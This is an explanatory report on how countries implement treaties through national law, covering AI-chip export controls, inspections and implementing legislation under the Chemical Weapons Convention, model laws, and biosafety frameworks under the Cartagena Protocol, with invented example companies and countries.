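Singapore and Malaysia differ from Arden. Both have laws on transit, and they ranked fifth and fortieth, respectively, in the Peddling Peril Index. But neither had a treaty duty to enforce American rules on chips. When Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, it accused them of defrauding the suppliers by lying about where the servers would go. Malaysia has since used the catch-all clause in its statute to require permits for exports and transit of American AI chips. In November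 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA.

China has even less reason to help. Epoch AI notes that selling the smuggled chips is legal there, so American investigators cannot expect Chinese police to stop the sales.

China has also responded with its own export-control law, which allows countermeasures against countries that abuse export controls to harm China's security or interests. In 2023 it began to require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The corresponding American threshold is 25 per cent for most goods and destinations. In November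 2025 China suspended the rare-earth rule and the ban on the two metals for about a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

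## Company declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the export-control groups, provides for factory inspections. Most of the plants inspectors visit belong to ordinary companies that make products such as inks, plastics and pesticides. Inspectors can enter because member states have agreed to pass unusually specific laws.

### What Articles VI and VII require

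Article VII requires each member to ban chemical weapons by law, with criminal penalties. The ban must apply to everyone on the member's territory, including companies, and to its citizens abroad. Each member must also set up a national authority and tell the OPCW which laws it has passed.

Article VI requires members to ensure that people make, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming, medicine and research. Members must also declare certain civilian plants every year and open them to inspection.

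The ban is much broader than the duty to declare because it covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. This is why American prosecutors thought they could charge Carol Anne Bond for putting toxic chemicals on a doorknob. The duty to declare mainly concerns three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and large-scale production of other organic chemicals. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority (NACWC), explains that the schedules reflect a chemical's toxicity, its past use in warfare and its commercial usefulness.

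| Category | Example | Members must declare sites above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any amount, except laboratories making under 100 grams for research or medicine | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
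| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Three especially toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 have lower limits, as low as one kilogram. The fourth category exists because a pesticide plant, for instance, may have equipment that could also make nerve agents.

### One plant, from its output to an inspection

Suppose Hollis, a company in a country with a complete implementing law, makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2027 and sells it to makers of ink and textile dyes. Thiodiglycol is one reaction away from mustard gas, and Iraq bought it from Western suppliers in the 1980s to make that weapon.

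Hollis's government has to tell the OPCW by early November 2026 what Hollis expects to make in 2027, and by the end of March 2028 what the company made that year. National law therefore gives companies earlier deadlines. In the United States, for example, reports on the past year are due at the end of February. Hollis reports where its plant is, how much of the chemical it can make, how much it made and exported, and what its customers use it for.

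One of those customers, Irwin, blends five tonnes of thiodiglycol into ink. Irwin does not make the chemical, but the Schedule 2 duty also covers companies that process or consume one. Irwin's government must therefore declare the company's site, although five tonnes is too little for routine inspections. Covering processing and consumption avoids the gap in Brome's solvent law, which left out a company that used its own product. Even so, the convention's members had to agree expressly in 2004 that companies must count stable scheduled chemicals that they make and use up within one production process.

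The national authority combines the companies' reports, adds the country's total production and its trade with each partner, and sends the declaration to The Hague. The trading partners declare the same shipments, though the two sets of figures often don't match.

OPCW staff then choose which sites to visit, partly according to risk. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports restoring 241 industry inspections. More than 4,000 sites are open to inspection, so even with that many inspections each year, the average site would wait over 15 years for a visit. Schedule 2 plants like Hollis's can expect inspectors more often.

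Hollis's government gets at least 48 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the plant, and the visit can last up to four days. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, the notice is five days and the visit normally lasts one day. The inspectors compare the declaration with Hollis's records and equipment, and they may take samples. They mainly look for signs that the plant makes Schedule 1 chemicals or that some of its thiodiglycol has gone missing. Hollis could clean a reactor in 48 hours, but forging years of consistent purchase and sales records would be much harder.

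### How inspectors lawfully enter private property

A company has a duty to admit inspectors only if national law requires it. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* law, for example, has separate sections on inspectors, inspections, and powers of entry and search.

Government officials escort the international inspectors throughout the visit and settle disputes with the company. For a Schedule 2 plant, the government and the OPCW normally sign a facility agreement in advance that specifies which areas and records inspectors may see and how they take samples. The company can ask for limits to protect its business secrets, such as covering equipment unrelated to the inspection.

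The information also needs protection after the inspectors leave. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes a policy that balances the need to disclose enough to show compliance with members' legitimate concerns about sensitive information. National law has to cover the domestic officials who handle the same data.

The United States had to make these inspections comply with a constitution that protects businesses against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho had turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner. But it added that an inspector could get a warrant without evidence of a violation if he showed that he had chosen the business under a general, neutral plan.

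The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* passes treaty duties on to private industry. According to the U.S. Code, the government can inspect a plant only after giving the owner written notice. For a routine inspection, it should give this notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, if possible. It must first seek the consent of the owner or the person in charge. If they refuse, it can ask a judge for an administrative warrant by explaining why the convention covers the plant and how the OPCW chose it. An owner who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection faces a civil fine of up to $25,000 for each day.

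Members can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, if they suspect a violation. If the owner withholds consent, the American government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. A judge might find another country's suspicions insufficient for probable cause. The convention partly addresses this problem by requiring the greatest possible access while taking account of constitutional rules on searches and property. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so this clause has had little testing.

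Congress also gave companies protections that had little to do with the constitution. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, a requirement that Congress later funded under the heading "Protection of United States Companies". Employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not come along, so a company need not fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a fine for an environmental or safety violation. If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can sue the American government, because the inspector usually has immunity.

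Other provisions of the U.S. implementing law limit the inspections that the convention requires. The president may refuse any inspection that he thinks could threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. The convention contains no general security exception, and a government cannot use its own statute to excuse a breach. If a president blocked an inspection that the convention requires, the United States would violate the treaty even though its own law allowed the refusal.

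### The American delay

The United States ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. Members had 30 days to send their first declarations, but the United States had no law requiring companies to supply the figures. The Senate passed an implementing bill that May. The House then attached it to a bill to sanction suppliers of missile technology to Iran, which President Clinton vetoed in June 1998. Congress passed the implementing legislation that October as part of a large spending law.

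Companies still had no forms to fill in. According to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999), the Commerce Department was still proposing its industry rules in July 1999. The State Department published its final rule on samples, records and inspections in the Federal Register on 30 December 1999. Companies had until the end of March 2000 to report, and the government declared their plants that spring, about three years late.

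Meanwhile, inspectors were visiting chemical plants in Europe and Japan but not in the United States, and other governments complained that their companies were carrying an unfair share of the burden. The United States did not pass an implementing statute until October 1998, and it then still had to issue regulations. Neither delay was due to a lack of lawyers or money. A count of countries with implementing statutes would have missed the second delay.

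### How many national laws are complete

In October 2003, six years after the convention took effect, about a third of its members reported laws covering all the key areas. That month the members adopted an action plan asking every government to close any gaps in its laws by November 2005. Most governments with gaps missed that date.

Since 2013 the OPCW has looked for seven "initial measures", which even a country without a chemical industry needs:

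- definitions of terms such as "toxic chemical"
- controls on scheduled chemicals, including reports on trade
- the bans
- penalties
- application of the penalties to citizens abroad
- a legal basis for regulations
- a national authority

According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 107 members had all seven in 2013. A report by the OPCW (2021) put the total at 118 and a speech published by the OPCW (2023) put it at 128, but growth has since slowed. In March 2026 a note by the OPCW (2026) counted 131 of 193 members with complete laws, 36 with partial ones and 26 that had either reported no law or sent no information. At the average rate since 2013, about two a year, the remaining 62 countries would need until the late 2050s to complete their laws.

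The number of states whose laws the OPCW classes as complete rose from 128 to 130 between 2024 and 2025 because it reclassified existing laws in the Philippines and Samoa after reviewing new information. The Marshall Islands, by contrast, adopted new legislation in September 2025, after three of its members of parliament visited The Hague that July for advice on a draft bill.

The figures also depend largely on what governments report about themselves. If a government doesn't reply to the yearly questionnaire, the OPCW generally leaves its status unchanged. Only nine of the 27 countries without a reported law answered in 2025. OPCW staff can check many of the others, since 159 members have sent the text of at least some of their measures.

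Bans are more common than the other measures. By July 2025, 153 members had fully implemented the ban on chemical weapons and 150 had the penalties to go with it. All members except Somalia had a national authority. The measures most often missing concern trade and conduct abroad:

| Members with the full measure | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for regulations | 95 | 142 |
| Reporting of trade in Schedule 1 chemicals | 103 | 136 |
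| Reporting of trade in Schedule 3 chemicals | 98 | 134 |
| Reporting of trade in Schedule 2 chemicals | 98 | 133 |
| Penalties for citizens' conduct abroad | 122 | 132 |

The last measure was the most common of these five in 2013 and is now the least common. Its early lead may have been overstated, since Gibson and Shirazyan's count for late 2010 was only 50. Some governments may have counted a general rule on crimes abroad in their answers to the OPCW but not mentioned it to the 1540 Committee.

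Countries with declarable plants need additional measures. By July 2025, 118 members had fully provided for inspectors' access and 127 for confidentiality. Many of the others have no such plants and so are not in default, but the OPCW says that some countries with declarable plants have yet to report the additional measures. If such a country's law does not in fact provide for access, a plant owner might lawfully refuse to admit inspectors.

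A national authority can also exist with little legal power. In Trinidad and Tobago, where the chemical industry is important to the economy, a ministry acts as the national authority until a law formally establishes one, according to the Ministry of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs' *Opening Remarks by the Honourable Minister of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs*. The OPCW attributes delays in passing these laws to elections, staff turnover, low priority and a shortage of people who can draft them. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia have abandoned earlier draft laws and plan to start again.

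Complete laws can also go out of date. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. Five years later, 82 members had updated their laws or did not need to, 12 were updating theirs, and the other 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW. Kiribati's statute, published by PacLII, avoids the problem by defining the convention to include any later amendments that bind the country.

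In a statement published by the OPCW (2025), a non-governmental group argues that even the seven measures are too few. The group wants all members to add export controls, chemical security and oversight of research that could serve both peaceful and military ends.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also requires each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making and keeping of biological weapons on its territory. The article doesn't specify criminal penalties or a national authority. The convention has no inspectorate and doesn't require members to declare their laboratories or vaccine plants. Members agreed in the 1980s to exchange information every year, but in many years fewer than half have done so.

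Negotiators worked on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A working group set up by the members in 2022 is examining verification and national implementation again, and CBW Events lists its ninth session for August 2026. Verification is difficult partly because microbes multiply, so a threshold in tonnes would miss a dangerous culture in a small fermenter. An operator could also destroy the culture before inspectors arrived.

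Governments have passed laws on biological weapons despite the lack of inspectors. In the 1540 Committee's 2016 review, biological measures were eight percentage points behind chemical ones, a modest gap given that the OPCW has hundreds of staff and helps governments draft their chemical weapons laws.

But a law passed under Article IV may do little more than let prosecutors act once somebody has discovered a crime. Japan passed an implementing law in 1982, 11 years before members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of their building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the authorities didn't learn what had caused it until after the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the anthrax, because the cult used a harmless vaccine strain.

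Routine inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention might not have caught the cult either, because it made its sarin in a secret plant that it was unlikely to declare. Declarations and inspections work better on companies like Hollis, which operate openly and have customers, records and licences they could lose. For those companies, the chemical convention gives other governments some evidence of whether a national law works. Under the biological convention, governments may have little evidence beyond the text of the law.

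## Model laws and legislative guides

The OPCW says a shortage of legislative drafters is one reason so many of its members still have incomplete implementing laws. International bodies try to help with the drafting. Some write a complete statute, while others provide little more than a checklist.

### Kinds of drafting aid

A model law is a draft statute that national legislatures can adapt. The African Union's Model Law on Safety in Biotechnology, for example, deals with genetically modified organisms. Godfrey (2013), in *Case Studies of African Agricultural Biotechnology Regulation*, traces it to 1999, when talks on the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on trade in such organisms, had stalled. Representatives of 28 African governments agreed on a first version in 2001. The Commonwealth's *The UN Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1994) contains another model law, which governments could use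 three years before the convention took effect.

A legislative guide explains the choices and leaves the wording to each country. UNEP's 2003 handbook on ozone policy, which deliberately contains no template law, tells officials to find out who uses ozone-depleting chemicals, check which ministries already have the necessary powers, and then compare instruments such as bans and taxes. It advises them to involve industry and the public early, because how a government sets up its rules often matters more than which standards it chooses.

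The first volume of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Handbook on Nuclear Law, from 2003, explains what a nuclear law should cover, including licensing, an independent regulator and liability for accidents. The second volume, from 2010, adds sample provisions.

The OPCW's *Checklist for the Legislator* lists each item a law needs beside the treaty article that requires it. For example, the definition of toxic chemicals appears beside Article II(2), and a law may either repeat the definition or refer to it. Drafters in any legal tradition can use the checklist, but it supplies no wording, so they have to write the text themselves.

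Governments can also ask for individual help. VERTIC, a non-profit organisation in London, drafts laws with officials free of charge, remotely or in their capital, according to its *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC*. It may suggest amending existing statutes, passing a new one, or covering several weapons treaties in a single law. The OPCW's staff also comment on governments' draft laws on request, according to the OPCW's *Model Implementing Legislation*.

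Drafters can also consult the OPCW's *Legislation Compendium*, which collects laws from members that have reported complete legislation. Albania's entry is a single statute from 2003, while Andorra's includes its criminal code, a decree on firearms, an industrial safety law and a data protection law. A drafter who saw only a model law might not realise that existing statutes could cover much of what the treaty requires.

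### The chemical weapons kit, clause by clause

Even a detailed text leaves a legislature with a lot to decide. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) has 28 articles covering the "initial measures" that every member needs. The OPCW's website lists it under model legislation, but its legal notice describes the articles as illustrations "not meant as model provisions". A parliament could still pass the text after filling in the blanks.

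| Part | What the kit supplies | What the legislature must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The convention's wording for terms such as "precursor" | Whether to refer to the convention's schedules or copy them into the law |
| Prohibitions | A ban on making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and on helping anyone to do so | Very little |
| Licences and declarations | A licence for facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, and a power to make rules on declarations | Who grants licences, what they cost, and which quantities companies must report |
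| National authority | A duty to set one up with the necessary "powers and budget" | Which ministry it belongs to, and how much staff and money it gets |
| Inspections | A duty to make sure that international inspections can take place | Who may enter a plant, and what happens if the owner refuses |
| Penalties | A list of offences | Whether the offender must have acted knowingly, and the prison terms and fines |

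The ban is the easiest part to copy because it mostly repeats the convention. Its final clause prohibits any other activity that the convention forbids to states, but the kit's list of offences has no equivalent, so a person who broke only that clause would face no penalty. A legislature might prefer this, since many courts would refuse to imprison someone for such a vaguely defined crime.

The offences apply to "any person", which the kit does not define, so they cover companies only if national law treats a company as a person who can commit a crime. German criminal law, for example, applies only to human beings, so Germany fines companies under a separate law on administrative offences. If a country with a similar rule copied the kit word for word, its chemical companies could have no criminal liability.

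The statute also omits the quantities that trigger a declaration, so Hollis, the imaginary company that makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, could not tell from the statute alone whether it had to report them. A longer edition, the OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), lists what the regulations on licences should cover, such as fees and the grounds for suspending a licence, but the government has to fill in the details. The United States took more than a year to do this after Congress passed its statute.

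The 2010 edition covers inspections in much more detail. A company must open its site and records and let inspectors take samples and photographs. The authority notifies the company, which is presumed to consent unless it objects by a set deadline. If it objects, the authority applies for a search warrant, which the court must grant if the convention's conditions for an inspection are met. An appeal does not delay the inspection. Some countries would have to change this procedure, because their constitutions require judges to decide for themselves whether a search is justified.

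The 2014 edition omits the warrant procedure but still relies on it. It makes obstructing an inspection an offence, but allows an owner to refuse consent until there is a warrant. A country that copied only this edition would need to find a suitable warrant in its ordinary law, which might allow searches only for evidence of a crime. Neither edition sets out a procedure for inspections by the country's own officials, although a footnote in the longer one mentions that most members have such inspections.

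The penalty clauses leave the same blanks for using a chemical weapon as for failing to submit a declaration, so the legislature has to decide how much more severely to punish the first.

### Ethiopia and South Africa

The African Model Law is much stricter than the Cartagena Protocol. It also covers products that are no longer alive, such as processed food. According to Godfrey, the 2008 revision allows an authority to approve a modified organism only on "firm and sufficient evidence" that it poses no significant risk. The organism must also benefit the country, contribute to sustainable development, have no adverse socioeconomic impacts and fit the ethical values of communities. A regulator could defend almost any refusal under these conditions but would find it hard to justify an approval.

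Ethiopia's 2009 law took much the same approach, whether or not its drafters copied the wording. It covered processed products and required a socioeconomic assessment for every use of a modified organism, including laboratory research. The US Embassy Addis Ababa's *GOE Passes Restrictive Biosafety Law, but Is Interested in Bt Cotton* (2009), a diplomatic cable, reports that the head of Ethiopia's environmental agency was the driving force behind the law. He had represented African countries in the protocol negotiations and wanted an even stricter bill.

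His agency had two employees who specialised in biosafety. One of its directors told the embassy that the agency was legally required to process applications but could not, and that no facility in Ethiopia met the standards in the draft regulations. The United States, a major exporter of genetically modified crops, had an interest in portraying the law as unworkable, but the admission came from an official of the agency that had to apply it.

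Companies could not meet some of the requirements either. Abraham (2013), in *Toward a workable biosafety system for regulating genetically modified organisms in Ethiopia*, cites a rule requiring the head of the exporting country's authority to take full responsibility for the information in an application. Foreign owners of Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to resist insects, declined to work with Ethiopia, although its government wanted the cotton for its textile industry. Abraham was not neutral, since the embassy describes him as coordinating biotechnology research at a state institute that hoped to test the crop.

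The law thus deterred applicants before the agency could assess their products. In 2015 Ethiopia relaxed some of the restrictions, initially so that its own researchers could work on non-food crops, according to *Genetically modified crops in Africa*. It later approved Bt cotton through an accelerated process, which *Commercial Release of Genetically Modified Crops in Africa* attributes to the government's wish to support the cotton sector. An Ethiopian consumer group had predicted in 2009 that politically favoured crops would win approval without proper study, and the speed of the process is consistent with that prediction but doesn't prove it.

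South Africa took part in discussions on the model law but did not add the model's strict conditions when it revised its own 1997 act. Its rules allow approval after a basic risk assessment. By 2009 South African farmers were growing 2.1 million hectares of genetically modified crops, which shows that the authorities were able to process applications, but not how carefully they assessed them.

South Africa also had far more experience. A government committee had set safety rules for genetic engineering in 1979, and officials had been handling field trials since the early 1990s. The country therefore had regulators well before it had a statute, while Ethiopia passed its statute before it had regulators. This difference in staff may explain as much of the outcome as the difference in the wording of the laws.

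### Who writes the texts

The OPCW's staff produced its kits. A lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, a research and campaigning group, developed UNEP's handbook with two assistants. Seven of the handbook's nine reviewers worked for UNEP, one was Bahrain's ozone officer and one came from a research institute. No company is listed as an author or reviewer. The Multilateral Fund supported the work, so rich countries indirectly helped to pay for it.

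Biosafety laws attracted more outside interest. The African Centre for Biosafety, a group critical of genetically modified crops, attended a 2009 African Union meeting on revising the model law. In a summary published in GMWatch's *New briefing* (2009), the group claims that the American aid agency USAID and the World Bank were pushing for uniform African laws, and that industry lobbyists were using the process to open the continent to their products.

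The embassy's cable supports part of this claim. In it, the embassy credits a USAID programme with helping to draft Kenya's biosafety law and get it approved, and mentions plans for similar work with Ethiopia's agency. The cable doesn't show that companies wrote any of the law's text. Helping with the law also didn't give the donor control over later policy. *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden* records that Kenya passed its act in 2009 and that its cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food in 2012.

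### Uptake and the problem of copied laws

Drafting aids have been easier to produce than to turn into laws. More than a decade after representatives of 28 governments agreed on the African Model Law, over 20 African countries still had unfinished biosafety rules and about ten had none, according to figures Godfrey cites from an African network of biosafety experts. He also contrasts the model with the policies of South Africa, Kenya and Burkina Faso, but he chose these countries because they led in biotechnology, which made them the least likely to adopt a restrictive text.

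The chemical weapons kit has a similar record. The number of OPCW members with complete laws has grown slowly since 2013, although the kit's free text covering the initial measures was available for most of that time. The increase might have been even smaller without it. In a document that lists the kit among its tools, the OPCW (2019) concluded that "more needs to be done".

*Strengthening regulatory capacity for gene drives in Africa* suggests that government approval is a bigger obstacle than drafting. The African Union development agency's expert network was mostly successful at helping countries word their biosafety laws. It was less effective at helping them get amendments approved by government, where outsiders must not apply undue pressure. This is the agency's own experience, but it fits the OPCW's explanation that elections and low priority also delay laws. A model law saves drafting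 time, but a minister still has to support the bill and parliament has to find time to debate it.

The main objection to model laws is that countries copy texts they cannot administer. Ethiopia illustrates the problem, even if its drafters wrote the words themselves. The risk is smaller for bans, because the police and courts that enforce them already exist. Licensing needs staff to read the applications, and inspections need people who know what a chemical plant should look like. If a country copies those clauses without hiring anyone, it has a law it cannot enforce, which is harder for outsiders to see than a missing law.

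Defenders reply that a shared text lowers costs and makes laws easier to compare. The savings matter most to small countries, which may have no lawyer who knows the treaty. Companies that operate in several countries also benefit if each law defines "producer" the same way. In 1993, lawyers gave every national delegation a manual on implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention because they feared that each country would implement it differently.

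A model law can also spread mistakes. If Brome's faulty definition of a producer had come from one, a dozen countries might have overlooked companies that use their own solvent. Even if the model were then corrected, each country would still have had to amend its own statute to fix the error.

The stronger reply to the objection is that a model law can require less of countries with little to regulate. The OPCW's 2014 kit calls for detailed rules on licences and declarations only "should the circumstances require". A country without a chemical industry can therefore pass the bans and penalties without creating an inspectorate. Ethiopia's law, by contrast, required written consent for every use of a modified organism, even in teaching. Two specialists might have coped if far fewer uses had needed consent.

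Recent guidance also helps governments run the systems their laws create. In 2024 UNEP and a UN regional commission published advice for Asian and Pacific countries on electronic licences for refrigerants, according to Refindustry's *New Guidance Released to Streamline ODS/HFC Licensing Systems* (2024). One example in the guidance is Vanuatu, which added these licences to the online system traders already use for other import and export documents.

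## National biosafety laws under the Cartagena Protocol

An international fund paid for draft biosafety rules in more than 130 countries to help them implement the Cartagena Protocol, which regulates trade in genetically modified organisms. Yet in December 2022, 19 years after the protocol took effect, its parties noted "with grave concern" that only about half of them had fully introduced the measures it requires, according to a decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the protocol's parent treaty.

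### What the protocol requires

The protocol, adopted in 2000, covers living modified organisms, which are living things with a new combination of genes produced by modern biotechnology. Modified maize seed counts because it can grow, but flour made from it doesn't. Each of the 173 parties must take "necessary and appropriate" legal and administrative measures and name a national authority to handle applications. It must also publish its laws and decisions in an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, and report on implementation about every four years. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the protocol leaves penalties largely to each country.

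The procedure for a shipment depends on what the buyer will do with it:

| | Seed for planting | Grain for food, feed or processing | Organisms for a sealed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The exporter or its government applies to the importing country | A country that approves the crop for its own market announces this in the database within 15 days | None |
| Importing country's decision | In writing, within 270 days, after a risk assessment | Under its own law; a developing country without one can declare that it will decide within 270 days | Under its own law |
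| If it doesn't answer | No consent | Neither consent nor refusal | Depends on its own law |

The procedure for seed, called advance informed agreement, applies only to the first shipment of a particular organism to a country. Exporting countries also need a law to implement it, because they must either send the application themselves or require the exporter to do so, and they must make the exporter legally responsible for the application's accuracy.

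In the risk assessment, scientists identify new traits that could harm wild species or human health. They estimate how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, combine the two into an overall risk, and recommend whether the country can accept or manage it.

The procedure for grain is simpler because one cargo may mix harvests from thousands of farms, and exporters did not want to seek consent for every modified variety in it. Its weakness is that grain sold for milling will still grow if a farmer plants it.

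### One maize seed, two importing countries

Suppose Jessop, a seed company, wants to sell insect-resistant maize in Delmark and Arden. Delmark has a working biosafety law, but Arden has neither a biosafety law nor a solvent law.

Delmark's authority receives Jessop's application on 1 March 2027 and must acknowledge it within 90 days, by 30 May. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* gives the authority 270 days from receipt, until 26 November, to communicate its decision. The application describes the inserted gene and includes a risk assessment. Delmark may require Jessop to pay for the assessment.

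The authority's scientists want to know whether the toxin in the maize could kill harmless insects. Jessop takes 60 days to supply the data. Those days don't count toward the authority's time limit, so the deadline moves to 25 January 2028. The authority then approves the maize on condition that farmers plant some ordinary maize nearby, which slows the spread of resistant pests. If the authority had needed longer, it could have extended the deadline as long as it gave reasons, and Jessop could not have treated a missed deadline as consent.

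In Arden, Jessop's application reaches an official in the environment ministry who has no scientists to consult and no legal power to approve or refuse applications. The 270 days pass without an answer, which does not count as consent.

Whether Jessop can ship the seed depends largely on where it is based. If its home country's law forbids such exports without the importing country's written consent, as EU law does, Jessop cannot ship the seed. If it is an American company, its government has no duty under the protocol to stop it, because the United States is not a party. Arden's customs officers may check the seed for pests and diseases under an ordinary plant health law, but no biosafety law allows them to turn it away.

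Arden's lack of a biosafety law may keep out mainly the careful companies. A company with a reputation to protect will probably stay away because nobody there can give it an approval to rely on if something goes wrong. A trader who mixes modified seed with ordinary seed is less likely to worry about that.

### How many frameworks are complete

In the second round of national reports, around 2011, 52 of 143 governments (36 per cent) said they had a complete framework and 56 said they had a partial one. The other 35 had at most temporary measures or a draft. By 2022, the share with complete frameworks had risen to about half of all parties, although the same 2022 decision found limited progress since the mid-2010s.

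Such counts may overstate how many parties have measures in place. In a 2014 survey, 23 parties said they had no operational framework, but only 109 of the 166 parties replied, and the response rate among the least developed countries was 50 per cent (IISD, 2014). The figures also rely on self-reporting. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* bases the share of parties with measures in place on their answers to two questions in the national reports.

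By June 2026, 135 parties had submitted their latest reports, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). The reporting rate was 95 per cent in the group of Western European and other states, 91 per cent in Eastern Europe and 63 per cent in Asia-Pacific. The combined rate for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean works out at about 79 per cent.

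The committee was also handling 26 cases of countries that appeared to lack the required measures. Eighteen had submitted plans to introduce them and eight had not. Ten of the countries are in Africa, eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, and eight in Asia-Pacific. None is in Eastern Europe or the Western group, where many countries apply EU rules. Ten of the 26 are small island states, whose parliaments may see little reason to hurry because their countries import few living modified organisms.

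If about half of the parties have complete frameworks and these 26 have little or nothing, roughly a third are in between. This is only an estimate, because the two figures come from different years and some of the 26 have made progress. Somalia, for instance, now reports partial measures.

Thirteen parties had not provided details of a national authority, so a company like Jessop might not know where to send its application. Parties must also name a contact for other countries to warn if a modified organism escapes across a border. This takes even less work, but twenty-five parties had not done it, including Romania and Brazil, which is one of the world's largest growers of modified crops. Countries that have staff and a law can therefore also fail to file the required information.

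### What the drafting programme produced

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, paid for most of the drafting, and UNEP ran the main project from 2001. Each national biosafety framework was supposed to combine a policy, a law, a system for handling applications, monitoring, and a way for the public to take part.

Evaluators visited 11 countries in 2005 and reviewed 38 completed frameworks. The fund's independent evaluation office (GEF IEO) concludes that the support helped countries ratify the protocol quickly, but that the projects had too few resources and underestimated the complexity of national conditions. Quick ratification can create an adoption gap, because a country that joins before it has a law is immediately behind on its duties.

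A later review by the GEF IEO (2016) cites the 2005 evaluation's finding that the programme's "goal was scaled down" to completing a draft framework, without having the mechanisms in place. A government could therefore finish its project without asking parliament to vote. The Montreal Protocol's fund could insist on working licensing systems because it paid to convert factories as well as to write rules, and so had more money to withhold.

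For some countries, a draft framework may still be the main result of the UNEP project. In 2026, seven parties that reported partial measures had published either no measures or only the framework. One of them was Paraguay, where farmers grow millions of hectares of modified soybeans. A company that wants to know Paraguay's rules has to look beyond the treaty's database.

As with model laws, drafting a bill has been easier than getting it passed, which the Convention on Biological Diversity's compliance committee describes as outside the control of technical staff. Belize and Libya sent their reports after the parties cautioned them for not reporting and the GEF offered them money for the work. But the committee saw "only limited progress" on national laws, which also require a minister and a parliament to act.

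The Marshall Islands, which passed its chemical weapons law in 2025, had only recently submitted a plan for a biosafety law. A biosafety law is harder for a small country because the country needs people who can assess applications, even if one arrives only every few years.

A country can also have much left to do after it passes a biosafety law. Kyrgyzstan has adopted one, but *National Biosafety Mechanisms in Kyrgyzstan*, from the Central Asian environmental centre CAREC, describes plans to help the government write the regulations under it in 2026. Kenya has both a law and a specialised authority, but Kenya News Agency's *Team formed to implement Cartagena protocol on biosafety* (2026) quotes an agriculture official telling a new committee that it "has to move with speed" to implement the protocol. Money is another obstacle. In the 2014 survey, 66 parties lacked predictable funding to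 build the necessary skills.

The compliance committee wanted the parties' meeting in Yerevan in October 2026 to urge countries to finish their laws and to invite the GEF to provide money specifically for this. Preparatory talks in August also produced a recommendation on reviewing the protocol's implementation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), mentions a decision on risk assessment of modified organisms but none on national biosafety laws. The omission suggests that the subject was not among the conference's priorities, but the release summarises nearly 50 decisions, so the parties may still have agreed to the committee's requests.

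### Why complete laws still differ

Two countries can comply with the protocol and still treat the same seed differently. Article 2 lets a party protect biodiversity more strictly than the protocol requires, as long as it complies with the protocol and its other international obligations. Many supporters of the African Model Law wanted to use this freedom. A party may also consider certain social and economic effects, such as those on farmers who depend on a local variety.

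The main dispute in the negotiations was over precaution. A group of exporting countries, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, wanted importers to base refusals on scientific evidence of risk. The EU and most developing countries wanted to be able to refuse a product while the evidence was incomplete. The final text requires a scientifically sound risk assessment, but also says that a lack of scientific certainty does not prevent a country from deciding to avoid or minimise possible harm. Delmark could therefore approve Jessop's maize and a neighbour could refuse it on the same evidence.

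The United States cannot join the protocol because it never ratified the parent convention. Canada, Argentina and Australia are also outside. Companies in these countries still need permission wherever an importing country's law requires it, so a complete law in Delmark also applies to American exporters. But the exporters' own governments have no treaty duty to make them apply or to check their applications. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Cartagena Protocol allows trade with countries outside it if the trade is consistent with the treaty's objective. A ban on such trade would have cut importers off from much of their grain supply because so many large exporters are outside the protocol.

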